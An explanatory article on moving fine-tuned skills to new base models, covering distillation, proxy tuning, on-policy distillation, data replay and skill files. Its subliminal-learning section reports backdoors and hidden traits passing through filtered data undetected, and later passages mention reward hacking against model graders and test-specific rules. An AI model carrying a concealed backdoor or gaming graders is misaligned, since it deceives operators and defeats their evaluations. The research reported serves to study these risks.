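The results were weaker on two other tasks. In the first, the model predicted the one-to-five score a person gave with a product review. Chen and colleagues tested the upgrade from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B using data from 100 people, with 450 training reviews each. The old personal models averaged 73.8 per cent, and the vendor's new adapter averaged 64.0 per cent.

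| Training on the new model | 128 reviews | 450 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation without the scores | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| Retraining with the scores | 73.8 | 75.1 |

Losing the scores lowered performance by less than a point with either number of reviews. Losing most of the reviews lowered it by 1.6 points for distillation and 1.3 for retraining. The limit of 128 stored inputs left out 72 per cent of the reviews. It had seemed harmless for film tags because it covered most people's whole history. Using invented reviews instead lowered performance by 4.8 points in a test with 20 of the people.

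The second task was to write headlines in the style of each of ten journalists. The researchers scored each headline from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the real one. On the two Qwen upgrades, the old personal models scored 12.7 and 13.4, the distilled models 12.3 and 13.6, and the retrained models 13.1 and 14.6. Distillation roughly preserved the old skill, but retraining scored higher for nine of the ten journalists on each upgrade. Part of this difference may come from the amount of data, since retraining used up to 1,000 articles per journalist and distillation at most 512.

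### The cost on a phone

Chen and colleagues timed the film-tagging upgrade to Qwen3.5-4B on a OnePlus 15 phone. Distillation on the stored films took 38 minutes and used 20 per cent of the battery. Retraining with the tags took 10 minutes and used about 5 per cent. Distillation took longer because it made eight passes through the films, while retraining made two. Each pass used about the same time and battery with either method. On the smaller Qwen upgrade, where both methods made eight passes, the times were almost equal.

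The phone did not have enough memory to train the new model while the old one was loaded. Heirloom runs the old model first, saves its outputs at 30 bytes per film, and unloads it before training the new one.

Without stored films, the phone needs 512 prompts to compensate, and the process takes over two hours and uses 60 to 69 per cent of a battery charge. This is still manageable for an overnight upgrade.

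### When the original inputs are gone

Providers often have no inputs to reuse, because the customer's data was confidential. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early solution that needs only five examples of the task. During the original fine-tuning, the provider also trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell real task inputs from synthetic ones. At the upgrade, the new base model uses the five examples to write similar prompts, and the provider keeps only those that the discriminator classifies as real. The old fine-tune answers these prompts, and the new model trains on the answers.

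The discriminator has to be built before the original data disappears, so the method can't be used for most fine-tunes already in use. *TuneShift-KD* (Guan, Ohene-Agyei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the discriminator with a comparison between the old fine-tune and its base model. GPT-4o writes new prompts from five examples, and both old models answer each one. The filter then measures the perplexity of both answers under the fine-tuned model. It keeps a prompt if the fine-tuned model's own answer has a perplexity below 1.5, which corresponds to a typical token probability above about two thirds, and the base model's answer has a perplexity of 1.5 or more. This selects prompts where fine-tuning changed the answer and the fine-tuned model is confident in the new one.

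The table shows both methods moving skills from Gemma 2B to Gemma 7B, with accuracy in per cent. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MBPP tests simple programming.

| Test and method | Old fine-tune | New base model | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, Trans-LoRA | 31.8 | 37.8 | 43.6 |
| BBH, TuneShift-KD | 31.0 | 38.2 | 45.1 |
| GSM8K, Trans-LoRA | 14.9 | 40.6 | 44.6 |
| GSM8K, TuneShift-KD | 15.2 | 40.0 | 44.8 |
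| MBPP, Trans-LoRA | 41.1 | 37.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP, TuneShift-KD | 40.9 | 37.8 | 51.3 |

Wang and colleagues call their transfer lossless because the new model does at least as well as both the old fine-tune and the untuned new base. That standard is easy to meet when the new model is much larger. On GSM8K, the old fine-tune solved 15 per cent of the problems, while the new model solved 40 per cent before training. The new model therefore had little maths to learn from the old one, and its gain of four or five points may come mostly from learning the form of the answers.

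The choice of prompts mattered a great deal in Guan and colleagues' experiments. Without the filter, training on the teacher's answers lowered the new Gemma model's GSM8K score from 40.0 to 36.7 per cent. TuneShift-KD's gains were 0.4 to 1.4 points larger than Trans-LoRA's across six comparisons, but this may be because GPT-4o wrote more varied prompts than the base models that Wang and colleagues used.

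Chen and colleagues tested both filters on film tagging and found no such benefit. Trans-LoRA's filter changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points, and TuneShift-KD's filter lowered it by 1.2 to 3.1 points compared with unfiltered prompts. They changed parts of both methods to fit the task, so this was not an exact replication. One plausible reason for the difference is that a teacher model that tags films gives useful probabilities for almost any film, while a weak maths teacher writes many wrong solutions that are worth discarding.

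Jung and Kim (2025), in *TiTok*, filter individual tokens as well as whole answers. For each token of a synthetic answer, they calculate

score = ln(probability from the old fine-tune) − ln(probability from the old base model)

If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.8, its score is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the probability was 0.9 both before and after fine-tuning, the score is zero, and the token shows no sign of the fine-tuned skill. The student trains only on the highest-scoring tokens in the highest-scoring answers. When the two vocabularies split the text differently, the method aligns the matching stretches and transfers the scores between them.

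The TiTok tests included a change of generation, from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, and a move from Mistral to Llama. Over all tasks and model pairs, TiTok scored about 10 per cent higher than the untuned new model, 8.5 per cent higher than ordinary distillation and 4.4 per cent higher than Trans-LoRA.

### Proxy tuning

Proxy tuning uses the same difference between the old fine-tune and its base, but without training the new model. At each word, an operator runs all three models and adds the old difference to the new model's output scores:

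adjusted score = new base's score + (old fine-tune's score − old base's score)

Adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities. Suppose there are two possible next words. The new base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the old base model 0.5 and 0.5, and the old fine-tune 0.8 and 0.2. Fine-tuning therefore multiplied the first probability by 1.6 and the second by 0.4. Applying the same factors to the new model gives 0.96 and 0.16, which become 0.86 and 0.14 after rescaling. A student perfectly distilled from the old fine-tune would instead give 0.8 and 0.2, because distillation copies the teacher's probabilities, while proxy tuning adjusts the new model's own.

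The method resembles copying a weight change, but it adds the change to the model's outputs, where the order of units and the rotation of activations no longer matter. The scores must refer to the same tokens, so a changed vocabulary is an obstacle. The operator must also keep both old models, because generating each new word requires running them. Proxy tuning is therefore more useful as a stopgap after an upgrade than as a permanent way to keep a skill.

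### Letting the student write

In the methods so far, the student learns from text or prompts chosen in advance. This causes trouble with long answers, because if the student makes an early mistake the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a point its training did not cover. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself and the teacher grades every token.

*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, explains a simple version. For each token the student writes, the reward is the log of the teacher's probability for that token minus the log of the student's own. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the reward is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. Maximising the average reward over the student's writing minimises KL(S‖T), the reverse of the divergence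 used in Heirloom.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer, so it does not show which step went wrong. On-policy distillation grades every token, which provides far more information. Thinking Machines cites results from Qwen in which an 8-billion-weight model scored 55.0 per cent on a maths competition after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU-hours.

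In another of the company's experiments, researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computing. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into finding a good strategy, and other instances need not repeat that search. When the base model is identical, an operator could instead copy the adapter with almost no computing. The experiment does not show that the reduction in computing would be as large for a new generation of model.

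On-policy distillation can also restore skills that an update has damaged. The company trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal documents and chat examples. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18 to 36 per cent, but its score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher on general chat prompts. Instruction following recovered to 83 per cent, and the score on the documents rose further, to 41.

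In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades only the words the student writes. If the student never produces the table names in a company's database, the teacher can't reward them. Thinking Machines therefore trains the student on relevant text first, then uses on-policy distillation.

Developers now use the method widely when they build new models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers, each grading the student's own answers in one field. This can move many separately learned skills into one new model. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports a smaller test with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in which a student learned from its teacher to reason more briefly without losing performance.

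### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can look for mistakes in the teacher's answers, but a student can also pick up traits that leave no visible trace there. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats and asks it to continue sequences of random numbers. A filter removes everything except the numbers. A student trained on 10,000 of these sequences may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

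Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) sets out the core of the argument, which takes only a few lines. Let δ be the small change that fine-tuning made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that lists how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

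ηJᵀJδ

The dot product of the student's first step with δ is η times the squared length of Jδ, which cannot be negative. So the step never goes against the teacher's change, and it goes partly in the same direction whenever the two models' outputs differ. This holds whatever the inputs are about. If δ came from a small step that lowered the teacher's loss on some task, the student's step will, to a first approximation, also lower that loss or leave it unchanged.

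A student with a different base model has its own matrix J′, so the step no longer contains the product JᵀJ that made the dot product a square, and the dot product may be positive or negative. The two models' outputs also differ for many reasons unrelated to the fine-tune.

A small experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the theorem. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a network that has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits, and its training never uses the extra outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights and is trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it learns to recognise digits.

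The theorem covers a single small step, while real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the digit network throughout training and found that the student's steps stayed weakly aligned with the teacher's task. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* adds that a smaller fraction of the teacher's change may be recoverable when the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point.

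### How far a shared base model is necessary

Several experiments are consistent with the theorem that the effect depends on a shared base. In Cloud and colleagues' work, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests of transfer between OLMo and Qwen models, in both directions, for three animals. Qwen students trained by an OLMo teacher that preferred cats named cats 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent before training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is required because the student has to link the unusual number patterns to the same internal bias that produced them.

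Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this is too strict. They trained thousands of students from small models whose starting weights and pretraining data they could compare. For each pair, they counted the students whose preference for the animal was higher than every control student's. Pythia and OLMo in the table are families of small open models.

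| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median increase among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits passed only rarely and weakly between models with nothing in common. Most of these models have only 160 million weights, and larger ones may behave differently. A refresh that continues from the old weights is probably more susceptible to picking up traits this way than a new generation, for the same reason that copying works better with a refresh.

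The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the rank of the student's adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions around the numbers. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the test opened with the same instruction as the training, but in 12.9 per cent without it. Tang and colleagues did observe transfer when they trained all of a small model's weights, so the effect does not require an adapter.

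Whole skills can also pass in this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, which raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 95.2 per cent. They then had it answer general instructions and removed everything that mentioned letter counting or spelling, which left 11,000 answers. A student with the same base model, trained on these answers, reached 59.8 per cent on letter counting.

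A student that completely lacked a skill could not learn it from the teacher's written words alone. The researchers trained a teacher to imitate a small random neural network, a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining. The teacher's predictions explained 92 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on unrelated word lists explained 38 per cent, and one trained only on the words explained none. For comparison, a linear formula fitted directly to the task's examples explained 27 per cent.

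This is too inefficient to be a practical way to move a skill, but it makes moving one safely more complicated. Recording probabilities made distillation more accurate in Heirloom, but it also passes on more of the teacher's hidden traits. Dubiński and colleagues gave one teacher a backdoor, a concealed rule to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered 23.5 per cent of such prompts in French, and none of the prompts with men's names. An operator who tested that student only on the task it was meant to learn would not have found the rule.

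## Experiments that retrain on stored data

Data replay trains the new base model on the original examples. Unlike distillation, it doesn't need the old model or pass on that model's mistakes. Developers also use replay to preserve a model's existing skills, by mixing stored examples into later training on something new.

Training examples stored as text can be used to retrain a new model, whatever its layers, sizes or vocabulary. But the same examples can work well for one model and badly for another, and many people who own a fine-tune no longer have the examples it was trained on.

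### One dataset on six base models

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a single dataset to teach reasoning to six open models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the dataset while training R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach an early version of R1 to reason. They then had it attempt each of a large set of problems several times and kept only the correct solutions, about 600,000 in all. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, some of them reused from the fine-tuning of an earlier model. The full dataset has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total.

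The researchers then fine-tuned four Qwen and two Llama models on this set, without reinforcement learning. The table gives the models' scores in per cent on AIME 2024 (a maths competition), MATH-500, GPQA Diamond (a selection of GPQA's science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
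| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, own reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

Within each family, larger models scored higher after training on the same examples. But the 70-billion-weight Llama model did slightly worse on AIME than the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, so size was not the only factor. The comparison leaves out the six models' scores before training, so it does not show how much each one improved.

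The last row is the most relevant to upgrades. Guo and colleagues also trained the 32B Qwen base directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0 per cent on AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent when it imitated the stored solutions. Thinking Machines had shown that a student with the same base model as its teacher need not repeat the teacher's search, and this seems to hold when the base models differ too. However, the solutions came from a far larger model, with 671 billion weights, and the result might be different if the old model were no stronger than the new one.

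### The same recipe on a new architecture

A stricter test repeats a whole fine-tuning recipe on a successor with a different architecture. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe for Olmo 3 7B, an open model with ordinary attention in every layer, to its successor, Olmo Hybrid 7B. Three in four of the new model's layers are recurrent layers related to linear attention, the same proportion as in Qwen3.5-2B.

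Both models first learned from long reasoning examples, which the researchers changed slightly for the new model. Both then trained on the same example answers, which they learned to imitate, and then on the same pairs of better and worse answers. AlpacaEval in the table rates the quality of chat replies.

| Test | Olmo 3, after examples | Hybrid, after examples | Olmo 3, after pairs | Hybrid, after pairs |
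|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| BBH | 51.0 | 47.3 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 66.7 | 79.6 | 72.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 22.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 25.6 | 43.3 | 56.3 |

At the end of training, the new model was ahead on nine of 15 tests and behind on six, including all four maths tests. Its base model had scored slightly higher on MATH than Olmo 3's, at 41.8 per cent compared with 40.1. Most of the maths gap opened in the last stage. The two models had equal AIME scores after training on the example answers, but training on the answer pairs then added 16.8 points to the old model's score and only 3.4 to the new one's.

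Merrill and colleagues expect that adapting the data to the new model would help, but they also mention other possible causes of the gap. The new model's scores fell sharply unless the software that ran it had particular settings, and its training on long texts had differed from Olmo 3's. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the data caused the whole gap. It does show that a developer can reuse an entire recipe on a new architecture and still get a model that is worse at some skills and better at others.

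### When the data does not suit the learner

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested the match between data and learner more directly. They collected two sets of solutions to 7,500 maths problems, one with long reasoning that included a lot of checking and backtracking, and the other with short, direct reasoning. They fine-tuned ten models on each set and averaged the scores on five maths tests.

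| Model | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 |

All five models with up to 3 billion weights learned more from the short solutions, while the five larger ones learned more from the long ones. The size of the model that wrote the solutions mattered in a similar way. The smallest Qwen model scored 20.4 after training on a 3B model's solutions but 16.9 after training on a 72B model's.

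Li and colleagues suggest that small models know too little about the subject to follow elaborate reasoning. In support, they found a much smaller gap for a 1.5B model that specialises in maths. Mixing one long solution with every four short ones raised the 3B Qwen model's score to 45.9, above its score with either set alone.

DeepSeek's results suggest that small models can learn from long solutions. Its 1.5B model reached 83.9 per cent on MATH-500 after training on them, whereas Li and colleagues' 3B Qwen model, also trained on long solutions, reached 56.2 per cent on MATH. The base models and test conditions differed, but DeepSeek also used over 100 times as many examples. A small stored dataset probably has to suit the model being trained more closely than a very large dataset does.

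A developer moving to a bigger base model faces the opposite risk, that the stored solutions are too short. Training a 32B successor on short solutions written for an old 3B model would still help, but in these tests long solutions raised the 32B model's score by 13.7 points more.

### Mixing old examples into new training

Replay's other use is to counter forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on something new. This matters whenever a developer adds skills to a model one after another, or trains an old model further to make a refreshed version.

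In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, Reynolds (2025) trained Flan-T5-Base, a model with 250 million weights, to solve short equations. The older skill was language inference, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a ratio of 15 to 1, a batch of 256 examples contains 240 equations and 16 language examples.

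| Equations : language examples | Share of language examples | Equations correct | Language inference correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Equations only | 0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 15 : 1 | 6.2% | 11.7% | 83.8% |
| 7 : 1 | 12.5% | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| 3 : 1 | 25% | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 12.0% | 86.2% |
| Language only | 100% | 1.6% | 86.9% |

Training on equations alone lowered the model's language inference score by 64.5 points, to 16.5 per cent, with most of the fall in the first 1,000 steps. Guessing among three options would score about 33 per cent, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the right form. Mixing in a small share of old examples prevented the loss and hardly affected performance on the equations. Reynolds ran each mixture only once. He measured forgetting on the same task he was replaying, so the experiment doesn't show whether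 language examples would also protect a third skill.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, looked for a general rule. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, mixing in between 0 and 5 per cent of the general text from pretraining. They measured forgetting by the loss on general text, and found that this formula predicts it closely:

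loss afterwards = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

Here D is the number of new tokens available, N is the number of weights, and p is the share of old text. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with the size of the model. Adding old text has the same effect in the formula as making the model larger. For a collection of maths problems, B is 9,135 and α is 0.74. With p at 1 per cent, 1 + Bp is about 92, so the middle term is about 28 (92^0.74) times smaller than with no old text. For Wikipedia articles, which resemble the pretraining text, B is 287 and α is 0.53, so the same 1 per cent only halves the term.

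Bethune and colleagues conclude that making old data 1 per cent of the training text is enough to prevent most forgetting. In one of their runs, the model reached its best result after 1,800 steps, each with 32 passages of 1,024 tokens, so 1 per cent would be only about 600,000 tokens.

Other researchers recommend far more stored data. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, finds that 5 to 15 per cent usually preserves a model's general abilities during continued pretraining. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports a test that trained OLMo 2 7B on a billion tokens of maths and general text. A mix with about 60 per cent general text best balanced learning maths with keeping the MMLU score. OLMo 2's developers had used about 50 per cent at that stage of training.

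These figures measure different things. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned gently on at most 30 million new tokens and stopped when the model did best on the new text. The OLMo test used over ten times as much data, included higher learning rates, and aimed for the best combination of two test scores. The right share of stored data depends on how far the new training moves the model, so a developer has to measure it for each case.

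Old data can even improve the new skill. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes experiments that moved some general text from the first stage of training to the second, keeping the total number of steps the same. This made the new data 1.87 times as efficient for following instructions, 1.49 times for maths and 1.09 times for code.

### Substitutes for the original examples

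Most developers of open models do not publish their training data, so someone who fine-tunes such a model has no original examples to mix into the new data. One substitute is text that the model writes itself. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a very small model on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition, one after another. With ordinary training, each new task made the model forget the earlier ones. In a second run, they had the model write examples of its earlier tasks before each new one and mixed these into the training data, and the model forgot none of those tasks.

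They also taught Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. It produced passages resembling web pages, articles and code. They then used KL divergence to penalise any change in the model's probabilities on this text. This almost eliminated the drop in performance on three general tests.

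Text from another source worked equally well with this penalty. But when the researchers trained the model to predict the outside text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than it did with no replay. They suggest that the model was learning another new kind of text. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from training Qwen models to predict public web text in the ordinary way, although its full method also adds a KL penalty. The penalty looks like the safer choice when the original data is missing.

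Replay can't add capacity to a model that has none left. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, then taught it Spanish. It could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without losing much English. Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, because small models are cheap to run. Such a model may be a better base than its predecessor but have less capacity for added skills.

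Self-written text also preserves only what the model that wrote it has already learned, which limits its use for upgrades. A new base model that never had the old fine-tune's skill can't write examples of it, so the old fine-tune would have to write them, which is distillation.

### Practice that a new model can repeat

A reinforcement-learning environment consists of tasks, software that responds to the model's actions, and a grader that scores the result. A developer can train each new base model in the same environment, where it learns by practising and finds solutions that suit it instead of copying an older model's answers from a dataset.

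Maths problems with known answers and programming problems with tests are the easiest to reuse. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues had another model generate test inputs for programming problems and kept the tests that caught incorrect programs. Such tests can check programs written by any later model.

The main drawback is that the new model has to make all its attempts again. Merrill and colleagues estimated the computing time for about 1.7 million attempts by Olmo Hybrid, using the software setting it needed for reliable output. Attempts of up to about 1,000 tokens would take around 200 GPU-hours, and attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens would take 58,900. For Olmo 3, the figures were 300 and 73,800. These estimates cover only generating the attempts, not updating the weights.

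Reinforcement learning can also fail if the model is too weak. Guo and colleagues first tried it on general models with 7 and 16 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME maths exam. Larger models improved a lot with the same approach, as did a model with 7 billion weights that specialised in maths.

Some reinforcement learning is hard to repeat for any model. When DeepSeek trained R1, checking software engineering work took so long that the company did little reinforcement learning on it. For writing and other tasks without a reliable grader, DeepSeek relied on examples checked by people and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. When another model does the grading, long training tends to produce answers that score well but aren't good.

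Stored data from live users or the physical world records only how they responded to the old model's actions. If the new model writes something different to a customer, there is no record of how that customer would have reacted. The same applies to a laboratory experiment or a robot's movement. The developer can still train the new model to imitate the recorded actions that went well, but the model needs a simulation or new contact with the real world to practise alternatives.

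### Logs of agents' work

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as fixing a bug by reading files, editing them and running tests. Its logs record each action and its result, so they can serve as training examples for a successor, but every agent program records its work differently.

Researchers have tried several times to agree on a format for agent logs. *AgentOhana* (2024) proposed storing the user's request, the model's name, a score and a list of steps, each with its input, output and next observation. In *Agent Data Protocol* (2025), Song, Ramaneti and colleagues reduced every log to alternating actions and observations. An action is a tool call, a piece of code or a message, and an observation is text or a web page. They converted 13 existing datasets into this format, and then from it into the formats used by three agent programs. This takes 16 converters,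 whereas connecting every dataset directly to every program would take 39.

The combined collection has 1.3 million records. Models trained on it scored about 20 per cent higher on average than their base models on tests of programming, web browsing, research and tool use. Song and colleagues found that training on the whole collection worked better than training on single datasets.

However, only about 33,000 of these records, or 2.6 per cent, come from the six datasets of recorded agent runs. One dataset of synthetic instructions supplies over a million, with an average of only 1.3 rounds each. The comparison with untrained base models also doesn't show how much of a particular agent's skill a successor trained on that agent's logs would inherit. Song and colleagues point out that recorded runs can only be as good and as varied as the agents that produced them.

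Companies have also begun collecting logs from working agents in common formats. In July 2026, Letta, which sells software for agents with memory, released an open-source package that converts sessions from Claude Code, Codex and its own coding agent into a single format.

*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents store their experience outside the model and periodically train the model on it. The paper considers storing either raw text and images or a model's internal activations, which can be more compact. Raw records are safer for upgrades, because a new base model may represent the same events with different vectors.

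### When replay is impossible

Replay requires access to the stored data. Riemer and colleagues write that developers usually keep training data private because it is proprietary, because paid annotators made it valuable, and because publishing it could breach licences or privacy. Replay is still possible for models with open data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a fine-tune of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super that mixes in part of the model's original post-training data, which NVIDIA had published, and text the model itself wrote.

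Sometimes the data no longer exists, as on the phones in the Heirloom study that had deleted their owners' film tags. In other cases, a company that hosts fine-tunes for its customers may hold only the adapters, while the customers keep the training examples. The company then can't retrain an adapter without the customer's help, but it still has the old models, so it can copy their weight changes or distil their behaviour.

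## Experiments with skills written as text

An operator can give a text skill to a new base model unchanged, with no further training. The skill's value then depends on how much it improves the new model's results and how close they come to those the model would get with a skill file developed for it. In tests from 2026, files developed with one model usually helped other models too, but often by less, and a few made results much worse. Hardly any of these tests involve a model and its direct successor.

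### How experience becomes a skill file

People can write skill files by hand, but researchers now often have models write them from an agent's own attempts. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, use a loop with four steps:

1. The agent attempts a batch of 40 tasks with the current file, and the system records its actions and scores.
2. A second model, the optimiser, reads the records in groups of eight and looks for mistakes that recur.
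3. The optimiser proposes lines to add, delete or replace. The system applies at most four edits at a time, so that one revision cannot wipe out rules that already work.
4. The agent attempts a separate set of tasks with the edited file. The system keeps the edits only if the score rises. It also stores the rejected edits, which helps the optimiser avoid proposing them again.

Suppose a company has an agent that answers questions from its sales database. After a few rounds, the skill file might look like this invented example:

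```
name: sales-questions
description: Use for questions about orders, refunds or revenue.

1. Read the list of tables before writing a query.
2. Revenue is orders.paid minus refunds.amount.
   Do not use orders.total, which includes tax.
3. Times are in UTC. Convert them to London time
   before grouping sales by day.
4. Keep every Python script to a single line.
   Longer scripts fail.
```

Rule 2 might come from nine failures in which the agent added up the wrong column. If the agent answers 30 of 50 test questions correctly without the rule and 37 with it, the system keeps the rule. If a later edit lowers the score to 35, the system discards that edit.

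The first three rules concern the company's data, so they should help any model that can follow them. Rule 4 works around one model's trouble with longer scripts, and a better model would perform worse if it followed the rule.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the agent, Yang and colleagues' files were short, at 379 to 1,995 tokens after one to four accepted edits. They raised the model's average over six tests from 58.8 to 82.3 per cent. On SpreadsheetBench, which tests spreadsheet editing, the score rose from 41.8 to 80.7. Producing each file took between 21 million and 214 million tokens, and the operator would have to repeat the process if the file did not suit the next model.

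Some of the rules are mainly about the test. One of the six tests, LiveMathematicianBench, consists of multiple-choice questions about recent theorems, and its file recommends choosing the strongest statement the model can justify over weaker true ones. The spreadsheet file recommends writing computed values even when the request mentions a formula, because the grader reads the values in the cells. Rules like these would help any model that takes the test, so a file can transfer well without containing much general skill.

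### Letta's case for text

In December 2025, Letta argued that text is a better place than weights to store what an agent learns. An agent's behaviour depends on both its weights and the text in its input, so changing either can teach it something. People can read a text memory, correct it and restore an earlier version, and different models can use it. Letta argued that learning stored in weights ties the user to one model and is all lost when the user upgrades.

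Letta sells a system that keeps agents' memories as text, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its claim about weights is also too strong. Copying weight changes between closely related Llama versions preserved much of the old skill, and distillation preserved nearly all of the old accuracy in the Heirloom upgrades, though neither method is as simple as passing on a file.

In a later post, Letta adds that text memories become more valuable over time, because each generation of models makes better use of what it reads. But it admits that current models do not write such memories well enough. The notes turn vague after repeated rewriting or stay too specific to one task, and they do not consistently change how an agent behaves, whether with the same model or a different one. Letta's answer is to train specialised "memory models", which are rewarded based on how well agents later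 perform with the text these models wrote.

### Skills that help other models

In *CoEvoSkills*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains from transfer. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write packages of instructions and scripts for 85 professional tasks. One session of the model wrote the package, and a separate session that could not see it wrote tests for the output and explained any failures. Once the output passed those tests, the system ran the task's official test, which returned only a pass or a fail. After a fail, the second session wrote stricter tests and the cycle continued.

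Zhang and colleagues then gave the finished packages to six other models. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | No package | Opus 4.6's packages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6 | 65.0 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 63.1 | 43.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4 | 54.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 8.4 | 50.8 | 42.4 |
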